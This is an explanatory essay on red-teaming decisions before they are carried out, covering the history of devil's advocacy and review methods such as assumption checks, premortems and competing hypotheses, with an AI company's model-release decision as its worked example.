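# Red-teaming a plan: inviting outsiders to challenge a decision before it is carried out

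## What it means to red-team a plan

Red-teaming a plan is an organised attempt by people with no stake in it to find what is wrong with its assumptions and reasoning before anyone carries it out. Armies and intelligence services have done this for decades, and governments and companies have copied them. AI companies now have reason to consider it too, because they must decide whether a powerful model is safe to release. "Red-teaming" also covers simulated break-ins to computer networks and attempts to make AI systems misbehave, so a plainer term for challenging a plan is "plan review".

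Suppose an AI company has finished training a model and wants to put it on sale next month with only light safeguards. Its staff believe the model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. They ran a trial in which fifty novices using the model wrote laboratory plans no better than those of fifty novices using a search engine. The chief executive will decide whether to go ahead with the sale.

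The company plans to release the model next month with light safeguards, and its evidence is the trial. Relying on the trial to support that plan requires several assumptions that nobody tested: that the novices knew how to get the best out of the model, that a hundred people were enough to reveal a difference, that a written plan is a fair guide to what someone could do at a laboratory bench, and that customers who connect the model to other software will not make it much more capable. The trial result could be correct and still give the company no good reason to release. The chief executive may have seen only a one-page summary of all this.

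A load-bearing assumption is a premise whose failure would change the decision. A reviewer can find one by supposing that a premise is false and asking what the decision-maker would then do. If the company expects a million customers by spring and gets half that, it earns less than planned, but nobody would add safeguards as a result. If practised users can get far better weapon plans out of the model than the novices did, however, the chief executive has to add safeguards or wait. A reviewer with two weeks should therefore spend them on the practised users. Whether an assumption is load-bearing also depends on the plan. If the company had intended strict safeguards from the start, its decision would depend much less on how well the novices had used the model.

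*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) similarly describes the original exercise as a team challenging assumptions and looking for blind spots while a project still awaits approval. The paper proposes that the team ask, at the start of an AI project, whether the problem needs AI at all, who wants the system and why, and what its owners must never allow it to do. An awkward answer is much harder to act on once a company has built the product and announced a release date.

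They also say that somebody has to track what the reviewers find, rank it by risk, fix what needs fixing and check that the fixes have not caused new trouble. The organisation need not act on every finding, but without this follow-up they call the exercise "merely performative". More exactly, a review is performative when an organisation holds and reports it although the findings could not have changed the decision. If the chief executive in the example has already promised customers the model for the first of the month, even an excellent review may be performative.

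### How it differs from an audit, peer review and model red-teaming

The company's release could pass several other checks and still be a mistake. An auditor, for example, looks at whether people followed the rules, such as whether the company ran every test its safety policy requires and whether the right person signed the form. A clean audit is useful, but if the policy requires the wrong tests, the auditor may have no reason to mention it.

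Peer reviewers check whether a piece of work is sound. They would look at how the company assigned novices to the two groups, how it scored the plans and whether the statistics support the stated result. A study of novices can pass this review and still be a poor basis for releasing a product that experts will also buy.

In model red-teaming, testers attack the AI system itself with inputs or tasks meant to bring out harmful or unintended behaviour. If they extract working instructions for a weapon, they refute the case for light safeguards, probably faster than any debate would have. If they extract nothing, the chief executive has learned what these testers could do in the time they had. The chief executive still needs an argument to predict from that result what thousands of customers will manage over the next year, and that argument is part of the plan.

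In practice, red-teaming a plan overlaps with other kinds of review and testing. A peer reviewer who asks whether the trial suits the decision has started reviewing the plan. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies miss the point of challenging a project early because they test what they have already built. That seems a little harsh, since an attack on the finished model may be the best available evidence about an assumption the plan depends on. The complaint is valid when a company runs the attack without ever asking which assumption it was meant to check.

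Employees often carry out plan reviews. An outside reviewer is a person or body that examines the organisation's reasoning and evidence but is not employed by it. This does not guarantee independence, since a consultant who hopes for another contract is an outside reviewer but still has something to lose.

### Why insiders miss faults

Commitment is one obstacle to seeing a plan's flaws. People who have spent a year on a plan have staked their reputations on it, and they have explained it so often that the weak step no longer sounds weak to them. Their colleagues may notice it sooner. *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making* (2025) drew on people's ability to spot biases in others that those others do not easily see in themselves.

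People who see a fault may also keep quiet about it. A junior analyst who doubts the novice trial has to tell the people who will write her appraisal, a few weeks before a launch they badly want. She may reasonably conclude that someone senior has already thought of the problem. If five colleagues reason the same way, the meeting ends in agreement and the chief executive doesn't hear about any of their doubts.

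Colleagues also share information, so ten people who have read the same documents and talked to each other for a year do not supply ten separate checks. According to *Making better decisions in groups* (2017), group members lose independence because they start with similar experience and evidence, and because they adapt to each other's knowledge as they talk. In a simulation of pooled estimates, reliability levelled off once the individual estimates were correlated.

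Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which cannot fall below ρσ² however many people join. If ρ is 0.5, averaging ten colleagues' estimates is as accurate as averaging those of about 1.8 independent people, and a thousand colleagues only bring that number to just under two. Suppose one outsider then joins the ten, equally reliable but with errors unrelated to theirs. Weighting the group's average and the outsider's estimate by the inverse of their variances raises the number to 2.8. An outsider who knows less, with twice the error variance, still raises it to 2.3, above the limit of two for colleagues alone.

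A release decision is not an average of numbers, and most outsiders make errors at least partly related to those of the people they review. An outsider who has read only the company's own summary has probably absorbed the company's mistakes.

American intelligence agencies met this problem in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. In their joint watch report two days earlier, the agencies had noted the Syrian build-up near the Golan Heights and the Egyptian exercises, but still judged a major war unlikely. Marchio (2023) describes the response in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month before the war, accepted Henry Kissinger's view that the agencies had failed less at finding facts than at interpreting them. Colby's staff blamed a "reinforcing consensus" and said analysts had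 seen so many confrontations that they had stopped reacting to them. In December 1973 the staff recommended a standing source of challenge from outside the intelligence agencies.

The best-known account of such failures comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the word "groupthink" in a case study of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In groupthink, members of a group censor their own doubts, silence dissenters and keep up an illusion of unanimity. *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* lists conditions that Janis thought encourage it, including strong loyalty within the group, isolation from qualified colleagues whom the group treats as outsiders, and high stress with little hope of finding a better option than the one the leader favours. Tests have given the theory only moderate support. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well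 after 25 Years*, counted tens of empirical publications against hundreds that cite the theory, and reported that most of the studies in Park's 1990 review supported its predictions only in part. But the case for plan review does not depend on the whole theory, because commitment, silence and shared errors can each hide a fault without the others.

### Where the term came from

The Catholic Church had an official critic long before anyone spoke of red teams. The Promoter of the Faith, popularly known as the devil's advocate, had to write out every possible argument against a proposed saint, even slight ones. In *Advocatus Diaboli*, Burtsell (1907) dates the first formal mention of such an officer to the papacy of Leo X (1513–21). The thirteenth-century date in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Friendly Fire* (2015) therefore seems more than two centuries too early. From 1631, no act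 in a candidate's case was valid unless the Promoter or a deputy attended. In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, John Paul II (1983) had the Promoter chair the theologians' meeting and report on it, but did not list arguing against the candidate among the Promoter's duties.

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. Their history deserves some caution because an earlier version, Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar's *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, relies heavily on blog posts and Wikipedia. The phrase "red team" dates only from the Cold War, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Advocatus Diaboli* (2016). Red stood for the Soviet Union in simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the American government.

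The term then came to have two meanings. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems, and the American standards institute NIST now defines a red team as a group with permission to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, as WTOP (2026) reports. AI developers adopted this meaning, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The older meaning remained in use in government. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA formed a unit called Red Cell, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge the assumptions in their plans.

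A popular and more dramatic origin story holds that after the surprise attack of 1973, Israel adopted a rule that when nine people agree, a tenth must argue that they are wrong. *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role* (Kaplan, 2017) presented this "Tenth Man" as a product of the official inquiry into the war. The familiar name comes from Max Brooks's 2006 novel *World War Z*, as even The Tenth Man Podcast's *The Original Tenth Man* acknowledges. The Mind Collection's *The Tenth Man Rule* quotes the 2013 film, in which an Israeli spy chief explains that "it's the duty of the tenth man to disagree".

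Oren (2022), in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, names two main proposals from the inquiry: stronger analysis units outside military intelligence, and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Israel also created a devil's advocate, which Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes as a permanent office whose experienced officers write papers against the analysts' assessments. Kuperwasser, who headed research in Israeli military intelligence until 2006, mentions no duty on the last person in the room to dissent. Unlike the film's rule, which makes the tenth person dissent once the others have agreed, the office chooses its critics for their ability and keeps them at work whether or not anyone has agreed.

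Colby's attempt in the 1970s produced no such office. His staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal, based mainly on interviews with intelligence managers, and found opinion "rather heavily against" a permanent arrangement. Some interviewees thought an assigned critic would drift towards extreme positions because everyone would know it was a role. Many preferred analysts to argue out their differences while drafting. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with the critic's view other than worry about it. Marchio recounts that the staff also conceded that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any real effect.

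People still disagree about what makes a challenge work. Some think an organisation should appoint a critic and supply a method, because people often keep their doubts to themselves when it takes courage to voice them. Others think a critic assigned to disagree is a weak substitute for someone who actually believes the plan is wrong. A more practical group would test the system instead of the argument, because one successful attack can settle a question that a month of discussion cannot. Others would bring in outsiders with access to the evidence and the right to publish what they find, because an organisation can easily ignore criticism that nobody else hears.

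## The case for an appointed critic with a method

An employee who points out a flaw in a popular plan suffers the consequences personally, while the organisation gets most of the benefit. The junior analyst who doubts the novice trial can therefore reasonably keep quiet, even when the company would gain far more from hearing her than she would lose by speaking. People who run military, intelligence and civil-service red teams want to change this by making criticism somebody's job. An appointed critic is told to argue against the plan whatever he or she believes, and so would have to explain staying silent.

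Leaders often fail to notice that people are holding back. George W. Bush decided to invade Iraq in 2003 without a cabinet vote, and later told the journalist Bob Woodward, "I could tell what they thought." Zenko (2018), in *Leaders Can Make Really Dumb Decisions. This Exercise Can Fix That*, treats this as a typical mistake and says that most employees keep dissenting views to themselves because they fear retaliation or expect nothing to change if they speak up. Appointing a critic addresses the fear of retaliation, at least for the critic, but speaking up will still seem futile unless the criticism reliably reaches the decision-maker.

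Two official manuals set out the method in detail: the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) and the *Red Team Handbook* from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), the US Army's red-team school at Fort Leavenworth. Both treat silence as normal in a hierarchy. The ministry's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers and managers knew that cold weather worsened a flaw in the rocket boosters but did not press the point with their superiors, partly because others were keeping quiet too. The ministry also cites Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people compared the lengths of lines after hearing a panel of stooges give wrong answers. Three-quarters went along at least once in twelve tries, although the right answer was usually obvious.

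The method is also meant to help people other than the critic speak. UFMCS has the most junior person talk first, or collects ideas on unsigned cards and shuffles them. The UK Ministry of Defence has everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice, with senior people last. A fixed list of questions also makes the critic's work less personal, because planners who know that every plan gets the same questions have less reason to feel singled out.

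The ministry has partly moved away from the idea of a separate critic. Its earlier guide dealt with independent red teams, but the 2021 edition mainly encourages staff to use quick techniques on their own problems, because a formal team takes time to set up and there are often no staff to spare. It still recommends a separate team for complex problems, which seems right. A manager choosing a supplier can run through a checklist in ten minutes, but a training course won't stop an analyst from being afraid of her boss.

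### Choosing the question and the team

A review starts with a sponsor, who sets what the UK Ministry of Defence calls the "exam question", fixes the scope and gives the team its authority. The sponsor should be able to change the plan. At the AI company, that means the chief executive, since a head of product who has already promised the launch is unlikely to welcome bad news. A good question would be "Does the novice trial justify releasing next month with light safeguards?", because the team can answer no and everyone knows what would follow. "Is the model safe?" would be a poor one because no answer would settle the decision.

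The ministry wants the sponsor to accept and act on the findings, but it warns that the planners may resent the team or dismiss it as inexpert, and that a sponsor may use the review for a "hatchet job" on a plan he or she already wants to stop. Writing down the exam question in advance gives some protection, because the planners can see whether the team has stuck to it.

A team can have two to twenty members, but the ministry considers six ideal. Groups of fewer than four lack variety, while those of more than eight become hard to run and individuals contribute less. The ministry gives no data for these figures, which look like a sensible rule of thumb based on experience. It recommends mixing experts with intelligent outsiders who do not know the subject. The AI company might choose a biologist with laboratory experience, someone who has run trials of this kind, two experienced users of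 the model and two good analysts from another field. The biologist can judge whether a written plan would work in the laboratory, while the analysts are more likely to ask why the company tested written plans at all.

Opinions differ on whether the team should be permanent. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers to form a new one for each project. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, would give permanent teams to American commands that plan continuously for large wars, and send outside reviewers to commands that plan only now and then. Gerber served on the red team of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013. A permanent team knows the plans and the people, which saves weeks, but it also has to keep working with those people. According to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), the British defence secretary has a permanent source of challenge, the Office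 of Net Assessment and Challenge, which gives independent advice.

Some organisations outside government have paid for criticism of particular pieces of work. In 2020 the psychologists Nicholas Coles and Daniël Lakens and their colleagues paid a red team to look for errors in a psychology study, and a neutral arbiter judged how serious each error was. An arbiter is useful because neither the people who did the work nor the people paid to criticise it can grade the faults impartially. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on their estimated cost-effectiveness, invited the public to criticise its research in 2022 and gave two entries $20,000 each. One argued that GiveWell handled uncertainty badly, and the other re-examined its estimates for water treatment. In both cases the critics were rewarded for finding faults and did not have to fear a bad appraisal.

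### Listing and ranking the assumptions

The team's next task is the key assumptions check, in which reviewers list everything that must be true for the plan to work and question each item. The hard part is finding unstated assumptions. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests searching the plan for phrases such as "typically", "generally", "experience has shown" and "would have to be". If the company writes in its release paper that its million customers will "generally" use the model as the novices did, the reviewer has found an assumption to question.

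The reviewers ask how confident the planners are in each assumption and what evidence supports that confidence. They also ask whether the assumption was once true but no longer is, in what circumstances it would fail, and how the plan would have to change if it did. The ministry then has them rate the assumption as "supported", "caveated" or "unsupported". A supported assumption needs no more work. The team explores or monitors a caveated one, and the planners have to rethink an unsupported one or adjust the plan to survive its failure.

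These labels describe only the evidence, so the team also has to identify the assumptions the plan depends on and start with those that have the weakest evidence. UFMCS instead suggests drawing lines between assumptions that depend on each other and starting with the one that has the most lines. This helps find a premise that supports several others, but it can mislead because an assumption with no links may still make the plan fail. For example, whether customers will connect the model to other software has little to do with how the company scored the trial, but being wrong about either could be enough to make the release a mistake.

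The American school also has each person write down, anonymously, how likely each assumption on the list is to hold. The group averages the answers for each assumption, then multiplies the averages together. In the school's example, the six averages run from 75% to 93%, and their product is 36%. The handbook first labels this the chance that at least one assumption is invalid, then correctly calls it the chance that all of them hold, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one fails. The multiplication is valid only if the assumptions are independent, a condition the school does not mention.

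The AI company's release plan shows why the exercise is worth doing. It rests on four assumptions:

- The novices used the model about as well as real customers will.
- A hundred people were enough to reveal a difference.
- A written plan is a fair guide to what someone could do at a laboratory bench.
- Connecting the model to other software will not make it much more capable.

If the staff think each of the plan's four assumptions is 90% likely to be true, and the four are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%. The staff are 90% sure of each assumption, but they have accepted about a one-in-three chance that the plan rests on a false one. The probability that all four are true is higher if the assumptions tend to fail together, up to 90%, and drops to 60% if no two ever fail together.

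Suppose that light safeguards would earn the company $30 million more than strict ones if all four assumptions hold. If any of them fails, the company has to withdraw and rebuild the model, which leaves it $45 million worse off. Before counting harm to anyone else, the expected gain from light safeguards is 0.656 × 30 − 0.344 × 45, or about $4.2 million, so the chief executive releases the model. The break-even point is a 60% chance that all four hold.

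A reviewer then asks how anyone knows that the novices used the model well. They had a twenty-minute introduction, and nobody compared them with practised users. The reviewer lowers the probability of this assumption from 90% to 60% and leaves the other three at 90%. The probability that all four hold is now 0.9³ × 0.6, or about 44%, and releasing with light safeguards has an expected loss of about $12 million, which changes the decision.

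The chief executive could adopt strict safeguards now, but it may be better to spend two weeks testing the model with practised users first. Assuming the test settles the question, there is a 60% chance that the result is good. In that case, the remaining three assumptions hold with probability 73%, and light safeguards have an expected gain of about $9.7 million. If the result is bad, the company uses strict safeguards and forgoes the extra money. By turning a vague worry about the trial into a specific test, the reviewer has given the company an option worth about $5.8 million, before subtracting the cost of the test and the delay.

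All these sums are invented, and harm to people outside the company would change them most. A chief executive who wanted to be 95% sure that all four assumptions were true would need each to be almost 99% likely. By that standard, the company should not have released the model even on its staff's original estimates.

### Attacking the plan

A list of assumptions covers only what the reviewers thought of while reading the plan. The premortem is meant to find the rest. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it, and UFMCS teaches a form that takes little preparation. The participants learn the plan, imagine that it has already failed, and each spend several minutes alone writing down reasons. The leader then goes round the room taking one reason at a time until nobody has any left. Nobody may criticise a suggestion, even by rolling their eyes. Afterwards the group returns to the plan, assigns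 each serious cause to someone who must propose a change, and keeps the list to review as the work proceeds.

The UK Ministry of Defence adds a step that makes the results easier to act on. The team traces each cause of failure back, step by step, to a decision in the plan. At the AI company, the group might imagine that the company withdrew the model in September after a customer used it to plan a dangerous experiment. The customer succeeded because he had connected the model to a database and a program for designing proteins. The company had allowed such connections from the first day because the trial covered only conversations with the model, and nobody had asked whether the result applied to anything else. The chief executive can act on that today by delaying the connections or running another trial.

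Imagining that a plan has already failed may help because it changes what people feel free to say. An engineer who asks whether a launch could fail sounds disloyal, but not when the leader has told everyone to assume it failed and explain why. Zenko, who runs these exercises with senior managers, says every one has produced at least one observation that struck the whole room as both new and obvious. In one, a chief nursing officer said a new patient care plan would most probably fail because the doctors would not cooperate. She had presumably thought so for some time. But Zenko judges these observations by how the room reacted, which doesn't show whether they were correct.

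The experimental evidence for the premortem is thinner than its popularity suggests. Klein has cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The experimenters analysed people's explanations but did not measure whether they were correct. People gave fuller explanations when they took the event as certain, but placing it in the past rather than the future, as a premortem does, made little difference.

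Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others wrote a general critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did no exercise. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the alternatives did. That is helpful if planners are usually overconfident, as they probably are, but it would be a mistake if the plan were good. A company also needs to know whether a premortem finds real faults that an ordinary critique would miss.

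Devil's advocacy is more direct. Once the planners have finished, one person argues that the plan will fail and explains why. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends giving the role to someone who had little part in writing the plan, preferably an outsider, and rotating it so that nobody becomes known as the pessimist. It also advises the advocate to avoid an adversarial tone, which is hard to do while arguing that the plan will fail.

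UFMCS gives the advocate a more demanding task. The advocate states the opposite of the plan's conclusion and tries to prove it, first with the evidence the planners already had and then with new evidence. The advocate then checks the original argument for faulty reasons, missing reasons and hidden assumptions. At the AI company, this means making the strongest case for the claim "We should not release this model with light safeguards." The advocate may find that the trial report mentions three novices who did unusually well with the model, and that the summary left them out because the average showed no difference. Three people prove very little, but their results are a reason to look at what they did.

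The ministry itself says the main danger is that people who merely go through the motions may trust a flawed plan more because it seems to have survived a test. Colby's staff heard another doubt in 1974, about whether anyone takes an assigned critic seriously, and group experiments have compared such critics with people who sincerely disagree. A defender of the method can reply that the advocate at the AI company does not need to be sincere to find the three novices, and that anybody can open the report and check. Sincerity matters more when listeners have to take the advocate's judgment partly on trust.

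### Proposing alternatives

Dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed for corporate planning in 1969, requires critics to produce a full counter-plan. A critic who only attacks leaves the chief executive with a damaged plan and no alternative. In Mason's method, one group sets out the existing plan and its assumptions. Another group takes the opposite assumptions, checks that they are plausible, and uses the same data to build the best plan it can on them. The two groups then debate in front of the decision-makers, who can choose either plan or write a third from the assumptions they still accept.

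In the AI company's case, the counter-plan would assume that practised users can get much more out of the model than the novices did. It might offer the model first to a few hundred customers whose identities the company has checked, with strict safeguards, and loosen the safeguards after three months if nothing worrying happens. The trial result fits this plan quite well, since the trial involved only novices. The debate would also show which assumptions each side relies on. If the two plans differ mainly because of one assumption about skilled users, the chief executive knows what to test.

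The closest method to dialectical inquiry in the American manual is Team A/Team B analysis. Separate teams prepare the best case for competing views, and each presents its argument, logic, key assumptions and evidence in the same format. They question and rebut each other, and a jury of peers judges the result or asks for more research. UFMCS reserves this method for important disputes where people are willing to put in a lot of time. The same caution applies to dialectical inquiry, because a serious counter-plan needs several people for a week or more, while a devil's advocate can prepare in an afternoon. A half-hearted counter-plan will make the original look better than it is.

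When people disagree about what the evidence means, reviewers can use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer of the CIA developed for comparing explanations side by side. They write the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They work across each row, marking whether the evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. Then they look for the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the most for it, because evidence that fits a favourite theory often fits its rivals just as well. Finally, they ask whether the conclusion would change if one important piece of evidence were wrong.

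The company could use such a table to assess what mainly explains the trial result. The model may give novices no real help, the novices may have used a helpful model badly, the trial may have been too small, or the scoring may have missed differences that would matter in a laboratory. The finding that both groups wrote equally good plans is the company's main evidence for release, but it is consistent with all four explanations and so does not show which is right. If a further test found that the model didn't help practised users either, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that the novices used it badly.

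UFMCS turns the table into scores. Inconsistent evidence counts as −1 and everything else as 0, and the reviewers multiply each entry by ratings for credibility and relevance. The school's example has five suspects for the bombing of a checkpoint and three pieces of evidence. The suspects score −6, −6, −4, −2 and 0, so the fifth looks most likely. The UK Ministry of Defence requires the hypotheses to be mutually exclusive, but two of these suspects could have worked together.

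The scoring also loses information. Suppose a piece of evidence would turn up 90% of the time under one explanation and 30% of the time under another. Most people would call it consistent with both, so it would score zero for each. But under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, finding it should triple the odds of the first explanation relative to the second.

Controlled tests of the technique have been mostly disappointing. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe, but only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort who used no set method. The trained analysts were better at judging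 which information was useful, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

A simple statistical correction helped far more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged across analysts, and the mean error fell by 61%.

In a 2019 study, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those who had learned it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and more prone to error. Martha Whitesmith, also in 2019, found that the technique had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give evidence too much weight because of the order in which it arrives.

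These experiments tested judgments about what was true, and a plan review has other aims as well. The table still seems worth drawing when a company needs to see that its favourite piece of evidence fits every explanation. Adding up the marks is much harder to defend. If the reviewers want a probability, they would do better to estimate it separately and average their estimates.

The same doubt applies to the rest of the toolkit. The UK Ministry of Defence cites many experiments showing that people are biased, but none showing that its remedies reduce that bias. It also argues that red-teaming could have led to a better outcome in Iraq, where the official British inquiry found the planning for the war "wholly inadequate". That may be true, but it can't be tested. The stronger argument for most of these techniques is that they require few resources and produce specific claims that people can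 check.

### Reporting and recording the reply

The team reports to the sponsor in writing, in a briefing or both, and the planners usually see the findings as well. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for conclusions that are fair, justifiable and impersonal, and tells teams not to shy away from hard truths. A useful finding names the assumption, gives the evidence against it, explains what would change if the assumption were false and suggests what to do. For example, "The novices had twenty minutes' training, practised users may get far more from the model, and we could find out with a two-week test" gives the chief executive something to decide, whereas "The trial has limitations" does not.

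Even a good red-team report can fail to influence a decision. Gerber's team at Central Command challenged two central assumptions about Afghanistan and Syria, and the planners acknowledged the alternatives but were not required to show them to the commander. Gerber would require planners to present them and to write down why they set a finding aside. The model is the American intelligence agencies, whose rules, by Gerber's account, have since 2015 required analysts to identify their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they rejected them.

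Having to reply in writing changes the planners' incentives. They may still reject a finding, and often they should, because reviewers make mistakes and some risks are worth taking. But a named person has to give a reason that others can read later. "We rejected this because practised users are rare" is a claim that the company can check against its customer records. An official asked Colby's staff what a policymaker was supposed to do with a critic's view other than worry about it. When a written reply is required, the policymaker has to accept the view, reject it with a reason, or pay for a test.

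The usual objection is that this takes time. Gerber replies that a bad assumption does much less harm if it is found in the planning room than on the battlefield. That is true, but planners must also spend time reviewing the assumptions that turn out to be good. Gerber's proposals allow for this. Training for ordinary planners could be as short as two hours, and there would be permanent teams only where the stakes justify them. Planners would also have to re-examine an assumption when forecasts, such as those of an ally's military strength, began to cast doubt on it.

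Planners sometimes say they already run wargames, in which a team plays the enemy and tries to defeat the plan. Gerber would use both wargames and an appointed critic. Wargames are good for learning how an opponent might respond, but the players usually accept the plan's premises about supplies, allies and politics. A plan can therefore succeed in the game and still fail in practice because, for example, fuel runs out.

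The US Army supported this approach for about a decade and a half and then largely stopped. Its red-team school closed in 2021 with no designated successor, and many commands gave up their standing teams while keeping groups that imitate the enemy. Gerber blames a lack of time and money, and people's dislike of being challenged. An appointed critic also needs a powerful backer who keeps supporting the role even after the critic has been inconvenient.

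## Whether an appointed critic can replace real disagreement

A powerful backer who protects an appointed critic still cannot make colleagues believe that the critic really disagrees with them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks this is a serious weakness. She argues that people who listen to someone playing a role do not rethink a question as they would if the disagreement were real, and that they may end up more attached to their original view. If she is right, appointing a devil's advocate could make a company more confident in a bad plan.

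Other researchers have found that groups with an appointed critic make better decisions than groups without one. This is consistent with Nemeth, who compares an appointed critic with a genuine dissenter. An appointed critic could easily be more useful than no critic but less useful than a colleague who thinks the plan is wrong.

### Why sincerity might matter

Suppose the AI company's biologist tells the release meeting that practised users could get dangerous help from the model. Her colleagues know she is good at her job and has read the same trial report as they have, so they have to consider that she may know something they don't, or that they may have made a mistake. Either possibility is a reason to look at the trial again. Now suppose the chief executive has asked the head of sales to make the same objection, and everyone knows he is keen to release. His colleagues know he is objecting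 because he was asked to, so his objection doesn't give them the same reason to look again. They answer his points, he lets them win, and they leave with several new arguments for the release they already wanted.

Nemeth gave Schlitz a similar account in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She thinks the challenge comes from the dissenter's belief rather than from the information, and that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says a single challenger, even one who is wrong, frees others to disagree with a majority. An appointed critic might do that too, since they also voice disagreement.

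Nemeth adds that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence of social pressure than it seems, because the case presented in court may have persuaded most jurors before they voted and the rest soon afterwards.

Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments on this question in 2001. According to *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, one compared a genuine dissenter with a devil's advocate and with no dissent. Genuine dissent was better at getting people to think original thoughts, consider the opposite position and change their minds. The devil's advocate led them to think of more reasons for their original view. But the participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, and may have assumed that he privately agreed with them.

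Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what people knew about the critic. Some participants faced a minority who sincerely disagreed. Others faced a devil's advocate and either knew that the advocate held the assigned view, knew that the advocate did not hold it, or did not know the advocate's real view. The experimenters measured the number and quality of participants' solutions, and the sincere minority did better than every kind of devil's advocate.

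Surprisingly, a devil's advocate who really held the assigned view had less effect than the minority, even though the listeners knew the critic was sincere. The appointment itself seems to have reduced the critic's influence. If so, the AI company should be wary of making the junior analyst who doubts the novice trial its official devil's advocate. The title would protect her from blame, but her colleagues could tell themselves that she was only doing her job.

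This result is about ideas, however. A group can produce many good solutions and still choose a bad one.

### When each person holds part of the answer

Real disagreement also affects what people choose to read. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied this bias in 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, working in groups of three. In some groups all the members favoured the same option, and in others they were split two to one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. A real split reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did.

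Confidence explained much of the difference, since people who feel sure of a choice see little reason to look for evidence against it. At the AI company, a team in full agreement might order another report on how little the novices achieved, while a divided team might ask for a test with experienced users. The experiment directly compared genuine and contrived dissent, and its participants were people with jobs. But it measured how groups searched for information, and a group may still ignore what it finds.

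Psychologists often test group decisions with a puzzle called a hidden profile. Suppose three managers must choose between releasing the model next month and waiting. There are four good reasons to release, and all three managers know them. There are six equally good reasons to wait, but each manager knows only two, and no two managers know the same ones. Each manager knows more reasons to release than to wait, and so arrives at the meeting in favour of release. Together, though, they know six reasons to wait and only four to release.

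The managers may still choose wrongly even if they all speak honestly and without fear. If each has a 50% chance of mentioning any given reason he or she knows, a reason known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, while a reason known to only one comes up half the time. On average, they hear 3.5 reasons to release and 3 to wait, so they wrongly choose to release.

In Garold Stasser and William Titus's classic 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was divided among the members. Stasser and Titus expected groups that began with a disagreement to do better than the others, but those groups did slightly worse.

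Two decades later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tried again with a better design in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). They had 447 students play members of an airline committee hiring a pilot. The best of the four candidates had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only three good and three bad attributes for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

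The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes, privately named their favourite and handed the sheets back. The experimenters used these preferences to put together groups of three that agreed or disagreed. Each group then had to reach a unanimous decision, knowing that one candidate was clearly the best. The results for the 135 groups with usable recordings were:

| Group before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
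|---|---|
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Even dissenters who were wrong seem to have helped, because the argument brought out more facts. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. In one of the groups that agreed, members told each other which candidate they preferred, chose that candidate and exchanged no information.

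The benefit of a wrong dissenter is the least certain of these findings. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had picked the best candidate, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant. A dissenter who was right brought a larger benefit, but the experimenters could not randomly assign students to prefer the best candidate, and those who recognized that candidate's merits despite a misleading set of facts may have been unusually good at the task.

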